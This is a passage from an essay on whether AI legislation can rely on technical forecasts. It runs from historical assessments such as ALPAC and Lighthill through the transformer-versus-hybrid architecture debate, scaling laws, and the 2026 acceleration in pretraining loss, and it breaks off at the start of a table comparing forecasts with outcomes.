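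Caputo's paper also reflects the time when it was written. It treats as credible the early 2025 reports that pretraining was reaching its limits, and explores a future in which many more companies would catch up with the leaders in pretraining. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that more computation in initial training was still improving models, and Anthropic's pretraining results improved faster in 2026 than before. A legislature would have been right to abandon compute thresholds in 2025, but not on the grounds that pretraining had reached its limits.

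Leicht's first premise therefore holds for the scope of these laws and for any rule that relies on a bottleneck, but is weaker for the duties the laws impose. However, the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mostly about transparency, which Leicht already accepts as independent of the paradigm, so the American statutes hardly test the claim about more ambitious legislation. The AI Act also requires developers to reduce risks, and it has needed a code, guidelines and a power to designate models to keep its terms usable.

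## Predictions about which architecture would win

If the scope of an AI law depends on how developers build AI, lawmakers need a description of AI methods that stays accurate for years. Leicht's second premise is that such descriptions soon become inaccurate. Governments have acted on judgements about AI methods since the 1960s, so we can now compare what their experts observed with what they predicted from it.

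### ALPAC and machine translation

By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had paid for about a decade of research on translating Russian by computer. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee judged the research by whether it would soon cut costs or meet a practical need, and set aside its scientific interest.

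The committee found little need for machine translation. The US Employment Service had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time one. The machine translations were also poor. Readers could decipher most of the raw output, but it was slow to read and sometimes wrong. When the Air Force had people correct its machine translations, a document took 109 days, while outside contractors could deliver in 65. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

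ALPAC estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on the field over ten years. Hutchins (1996) thinks $12–13 million is closer, because the total included work abroad and probably a good deal of computer equipment. After the report, most American funding stopped for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". The report did not cause the whole decline, since the projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had ended before it appeared. A group at the University of Texas kept going until 1975.

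Hutchins agrees with the committee that the machine translations were poor and hardly justified their cost. The committee's evidence about the future of machine translation was weaker. Its report printed samples from four systems, two of them experimental prototypes, and compared them unfavourably with a 1954 demonstration that could handle only a restricted set of sentences. When 22 translators tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six saw no difference. The main text of the report quoted one of the unhappy translators at length.

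One of the four systems was probably a forerunner of Systran, which the US Air Force began using for Russian in 1970. The "predictable prospect" was therefore about four years away, at least for readers who would accept a rough translation. Good translation took far longer and came from methods that did not exist in 1966. Hutchins's *Machine Translation* dates the field's revival to new approaches in the 1980s. Statistical systems followed, then neural networks, and in 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer as a translation model.

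ALPAC also recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on basic research on language and computers, at four or five centres, but its readers mostly forgot this. Reviewers at the Academy had feared that people who read the report in isolation would cut this research as well, so they had Pierce's recommendation printed at the front. According to Hutchins, the public and many scientists were still convinced that machine translation had failed for good.

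### The Lighthill report and Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research. Lighthill divided it into industrial automation, computer models of the brain, and a middle category, mostly work on general-purpose robots, that was supposed to connect the two. He thought the first two worthwhile and the third a disappointment. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program searching for a ten-step plan, with ten choices at each step, faces ten billion possible plans. Methods that worked on toy problems therefore failed on real ones.

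The council published the report in 1973 and cut its support for AI, especially for robotics at Edinburgh. Groups at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex survived, however. Lighthill had described the AI programs of the time fairly well. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and were working on ways around it.

Lighthill also looked 25 years ahead, and expected AI to break up as its useful parts joined neighbouring fields. This was a decent forecast for most of that time, as speech recognition, computer vision and robotics became separate specialities with their own methods and conferences. It went wrong later, when researchers in one speciality after another adopted neural networks and all of them began using much the same architecture.

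British policy changed well before that, in 1983, when the government started the Alvey programme. It was worth about £350 million, including industry's share, and AI was one of its main subjects. Ministers acted because Japan had announced a very large project and they did not want to fall behind. British researchers had still not refuted Lighthill.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Its planners expected the next computers to reason about knowledge as well as calculate. They planned for programmers to write facts and rules in formal logic, using languages related to Prolog, and for the computer to derive conclusions from them. Purpose-built machines would make many of these deductions in parallel. The ministry spent more than ¥50 billion over ten years, roughly $400 million. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing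 programme, which had a planned budget of about $1 billion.

The planners made this choice because companies were starting to buy expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to problems such as diagnosing faults, and ordinary computers ran them slowly. The project's engineers built working parallel machines with hundreds of processors. But mass-produced processors improved so quickly that ordinary workstations caught up with the specialised hardware, and expert systems proved expensive to maintain and often failed outside their narrow subjects. In 1992 the ministry gave the software away after finding few companies that wanted it.

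The planners were right that AI would need highly parallel hardware. Today's models are neural networks that run on chips doing thousands of calculations at once, but neural networks had almost no place in the original plan. A government could have predicted the hardware trend correctly in 1982 and still have funded the wrong kind of machine.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

*Perceptrons*, the 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is often blamed for the loss of interest in neural networks during the 1970s. A perceptron is an early kind of neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold.

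Minsky and Papert proved limits on perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights, when each unit feeding that layer receives input from only a limited number of points in an image. No choice of weights lets such a perceptron determine in general whether a figure is all in one piece. A one-layer perceptron can determine whether the number of black points is odd or even only if at least one unit receives input from every point.

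The smallest example has two inputs, and the perceptron should output "yes" when exactly one of them is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The output must be "no" when both inputs are off, so t cannot be negative. It must be "yes" when either input is on alone, so a > t and b > t. Adding these gives a + b > 2t, and 2t is at least t because t is not negative. With both inputs on, the total therefore exceeds the threshold and the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes".

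A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Researchers had known since the 1940s that networks of simple units could compute any logical function, but in 1969 they lacked a good way to train the weights in the inner layers. Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to several layers to be "sterile", but they called this an intuitive judgement and said that someone should investigate it.

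Many readers treated the theorem and the intuition as one result and concluded that neural networks were a dead end. The theorem is still true, but the intuition lasted only until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works out how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. Developers still train neural networks this way. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran later argued that researchers and funders had begun moving to other kinds of AI before the book came out, so the book probably deserves less blame for that shift than it usually gets.

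### The Frankle–Rush wager

These cases show how a sound technical assessment can turn into a bad forecast, but not how often that happens. People remember ALPAC and Lighthill because large consequences followed and later history made them look wrong. A committee that correctly called a method hopeless in 1975 would have left very little to write about. Hutchins mentions a 1989 Japanese report that reviewed ALPAC's conclusions for machine translation in Japan, and hardly anyone outside the field has heard of it. Nobody has a list of all the technical assessments that governments received, so the share that failed is unknown.

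A forecast written down before the outcome avoids part of this problem. In 2022 two researchers made a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language benchmarks at the start of 2027. Jonathan Frankle bet that it would, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face bet that it would not.

Rush expected to lose the bet. In *Podcast episode*, Rush told Potts (2022) that the bet came partly from interest in S4, a very different architecture that had done well on some tasks, and partly from preparing a talk on what had changed in transformers in five years. Rush had found almost no changes that a programmer needed to know about, since the innovations had come in data and training. Rush thought large models made developers conservative, because developers have to collect the computing power and build the systems years ahead.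 Chip designers might also build the transformer into their hardware, which would make every alternative harder to try.

Barber (2026) points out in *LLMs are complicated now* that researchers can tolerate a new kind of attention that runs 10% slower than the old one, but not one that runs ten times slower. Somebody therefore has to write fairly efficient code for a new design before anyone can tell whether it is worth using, while the transformer has already had years of such work.

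Forecasters have mostly agreed with Frankle. In May 2024, two users, will_aldred and elifland, posted a version of the question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Around September of that year, 13 forecasters gave Frankle's side a 72% chance of winning. The Metaculus estimate later rose to 90%, and by late 2025 it was 98%, from 19 forecasters. These groups are small, and the estimate rose partly because less time remained for anything to change.

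Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, were much less sure. In the market *Is attention all you need?*, they put Frankle's side at 56% around August 2025 and at only 64% by about April 2026. The difference is more likely due to the wording of the bet than to Manifold's traders seeing a rival to the transformer that Metaculus forecasters had missed. One trader asked whether hybrid models would count, which the proposition doesn't specify. Traders gave 97% in another Manifold market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, which counted any leading model still "recognizable as a transformer with modifications".

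As of early December 2026, the bet ends in less than four weeks, and Frankle will almost certainly win if hybrids count as transformer-like. If they don't, the result is less clear, because some of the strongest models with published designs are now hybrids.

### What counts as a transformer

In the original transformer, each token produces three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention mechanism compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and takes a weighted average of their values:

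oₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, where aₜᵢ is proportional to exp(qₜ · kᵢ)

Tokens whose keys best match the query contribute most to the output oₜ. This works very well, but the model has to store the key and value of every earlier token, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length of the text.

Linear attention, in its simplest form, leaves out the exponential and uses the match itself as the weight. The same sum can then take another form:

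oₜ = Σᵢ (qₜ · kᵢ) vᵢ = Sₜ qₜ, where Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

S is a grid of numbers that the model updates once for each token. It stays the same size however long the text is, which greatly reduces the computation needed for long documents. But a fixed amount of memory can hold only limited detail.

The sum in the middle of that formula is a form of attention. The right-hand side describes a recurrent network, which reads a text in order and carries a fixed-size memory. LSTMs, which the transformer replaced, are also recurrent networks. Both descriptions are mathematically correct, so one cannot use the formula to decide whether a model built from such layers is "transformer-like". State-space layers, such as S4 and its successor Mamba, also carry a fixed-size memory.

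Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Kimi Linear* that a model mixing linear and full attention outperformed one using only full attention, on both short and long texts. Nine months later their company, Moonshot AI of China, released Kimi K3, which uses a similar design but has 2.8 trillion weights, compared with 48 billion in the earlier model. The *Kimi K3* model card lists "New Architecture" among its features.

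The text-processing part of K3 has 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Of these, 69 use a refined form of linear attention, and the other 24 attend to the whole text. Moonshot changed those 24 layers in K3.1 Pro, which it released in November 2026. Each token in them now attends to at most 2,048 positions, selected by a trained component, so no layer applies full attention to everything that came before in a million-token document.

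Other developers have made similar changes. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba layers with a smaller number of attention layers. Barber contrasts Nemotron 3 Ultra with Meta's Llama 3 of 2024, which was a plain stack of identical transformer blocks. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes two common designs in recent frontier models. Some developers keep a few layers of full attention among the linear ones. Others use sliding-window attention, which limits each token's attention to a fixed distance back and so keeps memory use constant for texts of any length.

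Whether K3.1 Pro is a transformer depends on the definition. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires attention to do most of the combining of information across tokens. It explicitly includes linear attention, so K3.1 Pro easily qualifies. If linear attention did not count, only 24 of the model's 93 layers, about a quarter, would count as attention layers, and it would not qualify. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* treats "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components" as a different architecture, and that description arguably fits K3.

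Frankle and Rush would also need to know how the leading models on the benchmarks are built. The best closed models were still ahead of K3.1 Pro in December 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their designs for outsiders to count layers. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that found no non-transformer among the ten best models on major benchmarks. That supports Frankle, but the result of such a survey depends on the same choice about hybrids and on what companies disclose.

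### The forecast that nothing will change

Since 2017, the forecast that next year's best language models will use the same architecture as this year's has been right every year, if hybrids count. This simple forecast needs no expertise, and its nine years of success are a serious objection to Leicht's second premise. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art for language* (2020) asked whether transformers would still lead at the end of 2025. Somebody could have answered yes in 2020 and written a law on that basis.

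The no-change forecast would also have done well in some of the older cases. Had the Japanese planners relied on it, they would have expected conventional computers to keep winning and saved a lot of money. Anyone who claims to foresee a new architecture should have to show that their predictions are more accurate than the no-change forecast.

Forecasting from the recent record gives no warning when an architecture is about to be replaced. In late 2016, Google moved its translation service to a system built on LSTMs, then the leading architecture for language. Google researchers published the transformer paper in June 2017. A forecaster who relied on the recent record would have been most confident in LSTMs just before transformers began to replace them.

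A forecast that is likely to hold from one year to the next can still carry a substantial risk of failing over the life of a statute. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how long a run will continue when only its length so far is known. After n successes in a row, the chance that the next k will also be successes is (n + 1) / (n + k + 1). With nine good years, this gives 10/11, or 91%, for one more year. For five more years, about the time between the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and the start of its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, it gives 10/15, or 67%. The rule ignores everything that researchers know about architectures, and a well-informed forecaster might reasonably go higher.

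### Does a law depend on the architecture?

The larger problem with the objection is that most AI laws don't depend on architecture. The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not mention transformers. Their thresholds are based on the number of operations, and an operation in a linear-attention layer counts the same as any other. The same thresholds would have applied if Moonshot had built K3 entirely from state-space layers. Leicht's premise is about the paradigm, which can change while the architecture stays the same.

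Changes in training have improved language models more than once without a change in basic architecture. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained to follow instructions, to those of the original GPT-3, which had the same basic architecture and 175 billion weights. Reasoning models are also transformers with different training.

Moonshot's earlier models are a clearer example because, as SemiAnalysis notes, Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7-Code have the same architecture, down to the number of layers. Yet LabIndex lists a score of 62.0 for K2.7-Code on Moonshot's coding benchmark, against 50.9 for K2.6, and the newer model used about 30% fewer tokens for its reasoning. Someone who forecast the architecture perfectly could not have predicted that improvement or its effect on costs from that alone. One Manifold trader gave up a bet against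 the transformer for a related reason, expecting researchers to concentrate on reinforcement learning and mostly stop looking for new architectures.

Architecture can still affect a law indirectly, by changing how much computation a given ability needs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the move from LSTMs to transformers was one of only two changes that brought large reductions in compute. Dubach quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting that researchers will find another architecture with as big an advantage over the transformer as the transformer had over LSTMs. If they do, compute thresholds could go out of date quickly, even though the statutes don't mention architecture. The gains from hybrids so far look more modest. Moonshot said that K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient to train as its predecessor, but this figure includes gains from better data and training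 recipes as well as the new architecture.

Rules about hardware depend more on which architecture wins. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip. A model with full attention needs more of this memory as a text gets longer, because it stores keys and values for every token. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers do not store them for every token. The model still needs a great deal of memory for its weights, so the restriction still matters, but to estimate how much it slows a rival's long-running AI agents, officials would have to know which kind of attention the rival uses.

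## Predictions about scaling

Compute thresholds depend on the idea that more training compute produces a better model, though they would work the same way with or without the transformer. That idea comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The formulas have held up well, but the advice people drew from them and the announcements that scaling was over have not.

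### The first recipe and its correction

A common scaling law gives the pretraining loss L of a model with N weights, trained on D tokens of text:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure of the next word after "For lunch I had". The term A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having too few weights, and B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from having too little text. Researchers estimate the constants from small runs, then use the formula to predict the loss of a large run before paying for it.

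Training a model with N weights on D tokens of text takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between more weights and more text. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used answer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss fell smoothly as compute grew, and advised developers to use most extra compute to train larger models. They estimated that the best number of weights grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, where C is the compute budget. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text.

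Developers did roughly this. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion weights, on the same amount. Microsoft and Nvidia then trained a model with 530 billion weights on slightly less text.

In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was a waste of compute. They had trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In their fit, α was 0.34 and β was 0.28. The loss at each compute budget C is lowest when the number of weights grows as C raised to the power β/(α + β), which is 0.28/0.62, or about 0.45. Two other methods in the paper gave 0.49 and 0.50. They therefore advised increasing size and text about equally, so that ten times more compute means roughly three times more of each.

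To test this, they trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about as much compute as Gopher but a quarter of the weights. The losses below come from putting each model's numbers into their formula, where E is 1.69. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
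| Loss from too few weights | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from too little text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU score | 60% | 67.5% |

Too little training text added almost five times as much to Gopher's prediction error as too few weights did, and adding more weights would hardly have helped.

Kaplan's team had been right that loss falls predictably with compute, but details of their small experiments made their recipe wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much a model adjusts its weights as training goes on. Kaplan's team had not matched the schedule to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues reproduced the discrepancy in 2024 and attributed it to other causes, including a warm-up period that was too long for the smallest models, so Hoffmann's explanation was partly mistaken.

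Hoffmann's recipe was also soon outdated as practical advice. It minimises the cost of training but leaves out the cost of answering users, which is lower for a small model. In 2024 Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

A statute drafted in 2021 to cover models with more than 200 billion weights would have covered Gopher and missed Chinchilla, the better model. A threshold based on training compute would have treated the two almost alike. Legislators who chose compute over model size avoided this mistake, but they were drafting after 2022 and already knew about Chinchilla.

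### Claims that scaling had hit a wall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in *Nautilus* in the same month as the Chinchilla paper. He argued that scaling laws were only observations, which could stop holding, and that predicting text was a poor measure of understanding. The title was wrong as a forecast of the near future, since OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 within a year. His worry about what the measure captures was reasonable, though, and it comes up again with the 2026 data.

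Before the next round of doubts started inside the industry, Leicht (2024) warned in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that progress might pause because investors lost patience or because language models turned out to be unsuited to important tasks. A pause would make politicians complacent and earlier warnings look foolish. Chips would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so progress after the pause could be explosive. Leicht advised policy advocates to hedge their predictions and governments to build expertise.

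In November 2024, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman replied on X that "there is no wall".

Sutskever gave the best-known version in December at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver, where he said that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing but the supply of human text does not, because there is only one internet. He gave no date, and people often repeated the remark as though he had said pretraining had already stopped working.

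Scaling laws predict diminishing returns, so disappointing returns do not by themselves mean that a law has failed. With Hoffmann's exponents, ten times more compute removes about 30% of the avoidable loss, and removing 30% of what remains takes another tenfold increase. A company can decide that this improvement is not worth the money even if the formula is accurate. The reports of late 2024 mostly concerned what companies thought worth paying for, but some readers took them as evidence about what was technically possible.

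The policy papers of early 2025 were more careful than that. Caputo wrote that the pretraining paradigm "may be" hitting a wall, and asked what that would mean for regulation. Ord's conclusions depended on where companies would spend their extra inference compute, and Ord argued that compute thresholds would be seriously undermined if most of it went to answering users. These hedges matter when judging the papers now, but a legislator who read only the summaries would still have concluded that the largest training runs were becoming less important.

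OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the model widely identified with Orion, in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written that autumn, describes the disappointment with GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT model had used about a hundred times more than its predecessor.

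Transformer nevertheless concluded that the pause was temporary, and gave checkable reasons. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Continuing the old trend would have required a run of 10²⁷ operations, occupying around half of those chips for three months when the company also needed them for users and experiments. Reasoning models offered similar gains for much less compute. Large pretraining runs would become attractive again as new data centres opened and the gains from reasoning models ran out. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and Josh You did not expect a run of 10²⁷ operations before 2027.

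GPT-6 Astra came close to that mark a few months early, with an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations in September 2026. The forecast is impressive for its method, which relied on chip counts and budgets instead of opinions about whether scaling works. The match should be treated with some caution, because the estimate for GPT-6 Astra also comes from Epoch and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

Other well-informed people were unsure throughout 2025. In May, *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) mentioned evidence, "or at least rumors", that pretraining was still yielding substantial returns, perhaps from better algorithms, better data or larger runs. A few months later, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025) described the returns as weaker than they used to be. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that no company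 had yet carried out a single run larger than GPT-4.5's, but stressed how uncertain they were. OpenAI's pretraining results began to improve much faster that same month.

### OpenAI's loss series and the break of 2026

Outsiders learned about the change nine months later. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published results for the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5, partly to support a proposal for shared limits on AI development. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

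The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Log-perplexity is the average of this loss over every token in the test text.

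overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Converted back into probabilities, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, GPT-4 a 40% chance and the later model a 47% chance. (These are geometric averages.) The differences look small for such a large change in what the models can do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss.

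Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of the 13 released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate brought as much improvement as the old line predicted for the next five years. The ratio depends on the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a range of roughly four to ten from METR, the evaluation organisation where Cotra and Denain work.

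A straight line also makes progress in the earlier period look steadier than it was. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.2 had little advantage in pretraining over GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-4.5 was an exception and scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. A much larger training run had therefore produced a lower loss in early 2025, when people were saying that scaling had hit a wall, but OpenAI did not find the result worth the cost.

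The reporters of late 2024 were largely right about OpenAI. Its pretraining had nearly stopped improving, and most of its progress until the end of 2025 came from other sources. The mistake was to treat this as a forecast, and perhaps also to treat one company as representative of the industry. Anthropic released a loss curve in December 2026, and Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster during 2026, but the break is less clear. The two companies used different test texts, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

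There are several reasons to be careful with OpenAI's series. The test text comes from the company's own code, and OpenAI admits that there isn't much of it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, for example, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the flat stretch after GPT-4 looks flatter than it was. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the switch cannot easily explain a break in 2026.

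Toby Ord raised a broader worry that the curve's shape might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Newer models train on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general improvement. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, examined this indirectly with 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. Measuring their base models on code, web text or a mixture of other material made little difference. This gives some reassurance about using code as a test, although OpenAI's models may have been pretrained differently. Raschka and *Don't Worry About the Vase* accept that pretraining has started to improve again, and Anthropic's curve gives weak independent support. The acceleration is probably real, but its size is much less certain.

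### Larger runs or better algorithms?

The loss series alone cannot show why pretraining improved. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, because the published chart plots it only against dates. Researchers often combine compute and method into "effective compute", which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software. A run of 10²⁶ operations with a fourfold gain has the same effective compute as a run of 4 × 10²⁶ without one. The two should reach about the same loss, so an outsider who saw only the loss could not tell which run had taken place.

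gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an undramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed its problems and applied the research it had accumulated to a model with the codename Spud, which appeared around March 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described Spud as two years of research bearing fruit at once. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than its recent runs had needed, so it could scale up quickly, perhaps several times. gw estimates five to six months between Spud and the next big base model, which leaves enough time for a large run of three or four months.

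gw does not claim to know that this is true, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat. It resembles the explosive recovery that Leicht had warned of in 2024, when resources pile up during a pause. But the pause affected pretraining and not AI as a whole, so there was never the lull in public attention that Leicht had feared.

At Anthropic, algorithms seem to have mattered more, judging by Kaplan's account of the company's 2026 models.

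It may not be possible to divide the credit for progress between better techniques and larger scale. Many of the past improvements that lowered pretraining loss helped more at larger scales, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Suppose a new technique doubles the efficiency of a small training run and makes a huge one five times as efficient. A company that adopts it and also builds a huge data centre gets a gain that neither change would have produced alone.

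Whether pretraining recovered mainly because of larger runs or better algorithms still matters for compute thresholds. If larger runs were the main cause, defenders of thresholds were right to expect the best models to be among those trained with the most compute, and those who declared thresholds obsolete in early 2025 gave up on them too soon. If better algorithms were the main cause, thresholds are less reliable even though pretraining has recovered, because a competitor can reach the same loss with a smaller run. Scale-dependent algorithms would weaken thresholds less, because they help small developers less.

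OpenAI and Anthropic may have taken different approaches. In that case, a threshold of 10²⁶ would work reasonably well for GPT-6 Astra but badly for many of the Claude models that compete with it. Neither side of the 2025 debate said much about companies diverging in this way, because both were arguing about whether pretraining in general had a future.

### Leicht's snapshot after seventeen months

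Leicht's July 2025 description of the paradigm in *A Moving Target* is a fair test of the argument's second premise, because Leicht was trying to be accurate and expected the description to go out of date.

Much of Leicht's snapshot proved accurate. Leicht expected AI agents trained with extensive reinforcement learning to work alone for long periods. METR measures this kind of progress with a "time horizon", the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans. At an 80% success rate, the best models reached three hours in April 2026, which most forecasters had not expected until the end of the year. The snapshot also treated the size of a pretraining run as a weak guide to which systems need regulation, and the Claude models of 2026 support that view.

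It gave little reason to expect the recovery of pretraining, which began about seven months later. It also suggested that job losses would come sector by sector, starting with work such as software engineering. There had been no large effect on total employment by October 2026, but total employment is a poor test of a prediction about particular sectors.

A drafter who relied on this snapshot would have written good rules for agents and paid too little attention to very large training runs. This is better than Leicht's argument might suggest, but seven months is a very short time for a statute. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act the month before Leicht's essay, and the act's duties had not begun when OpenAI's pretraining trend changed, or by the end of 2026.

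### Do forecasts of capability do better?

One can accept all this and still argue that the trend in overall capability continues even as methods change. If so, a legislature can plan for what AI will be able to do without worrying about how developers will achieve it.

Overall AI progress should be smoother than progress from any single method, because companies can shift resources between methods. They divide a limited supply of chips between pretraining, later training and inference, and when gains from one slow down, they move chips to whichever gives the best return. For example, OpenAI's models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025, while their pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning does not affect, hardly moved.

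Ivanov used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many tests, to estimate how fast reasoning models with public weights improved when the loss of their base models stayed the same. His estimate was 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best public models overall. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better pretraining, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

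The ECI's trend in 2026 supports the objection. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154, and its *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 14 or 15 points a year, close to the 16.6 a year that Epoch has estimated for the frontier. A forecaster who had simply extended the trend line in late 2025 would have done well, even though OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster between those two dates.

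METR was puzzled that neither the ECI nor its own index changed slope when the loss did. In a 5 December research note described by Techkoll, three of its researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI's models may have relied more on that ability before 2026 and more on pretraining afterwards. The researchers present this as a possible explanation that they have not fully tested.

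The trend line steepened around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up by 90% and dates the change to April. Extending the earlier line for two years would have predicted a level for April 2026 that the best model reached around May 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration in one of its four measures, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such tasks.

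*METR Time Horizons* describes an even larger change, with the estimated doubling time for time horizons falling from seven months to about three and a half. Over two years, time horizons would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and more than 100-fold at the faster one. So when methods change, a trend in capability can continue, as in 2026, or shift, as in 2024, and it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted which would happen.

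### What happened to the forecasts people made

Extending a trend line after the results are known is easier than forecasting them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd's own forecasts included formal predictions for LEAP, a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Lifland and Kokotajlo also compared predictions with outcomes for *AI 2027*, their scenario of very rapid progress, published in April 2025.

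| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
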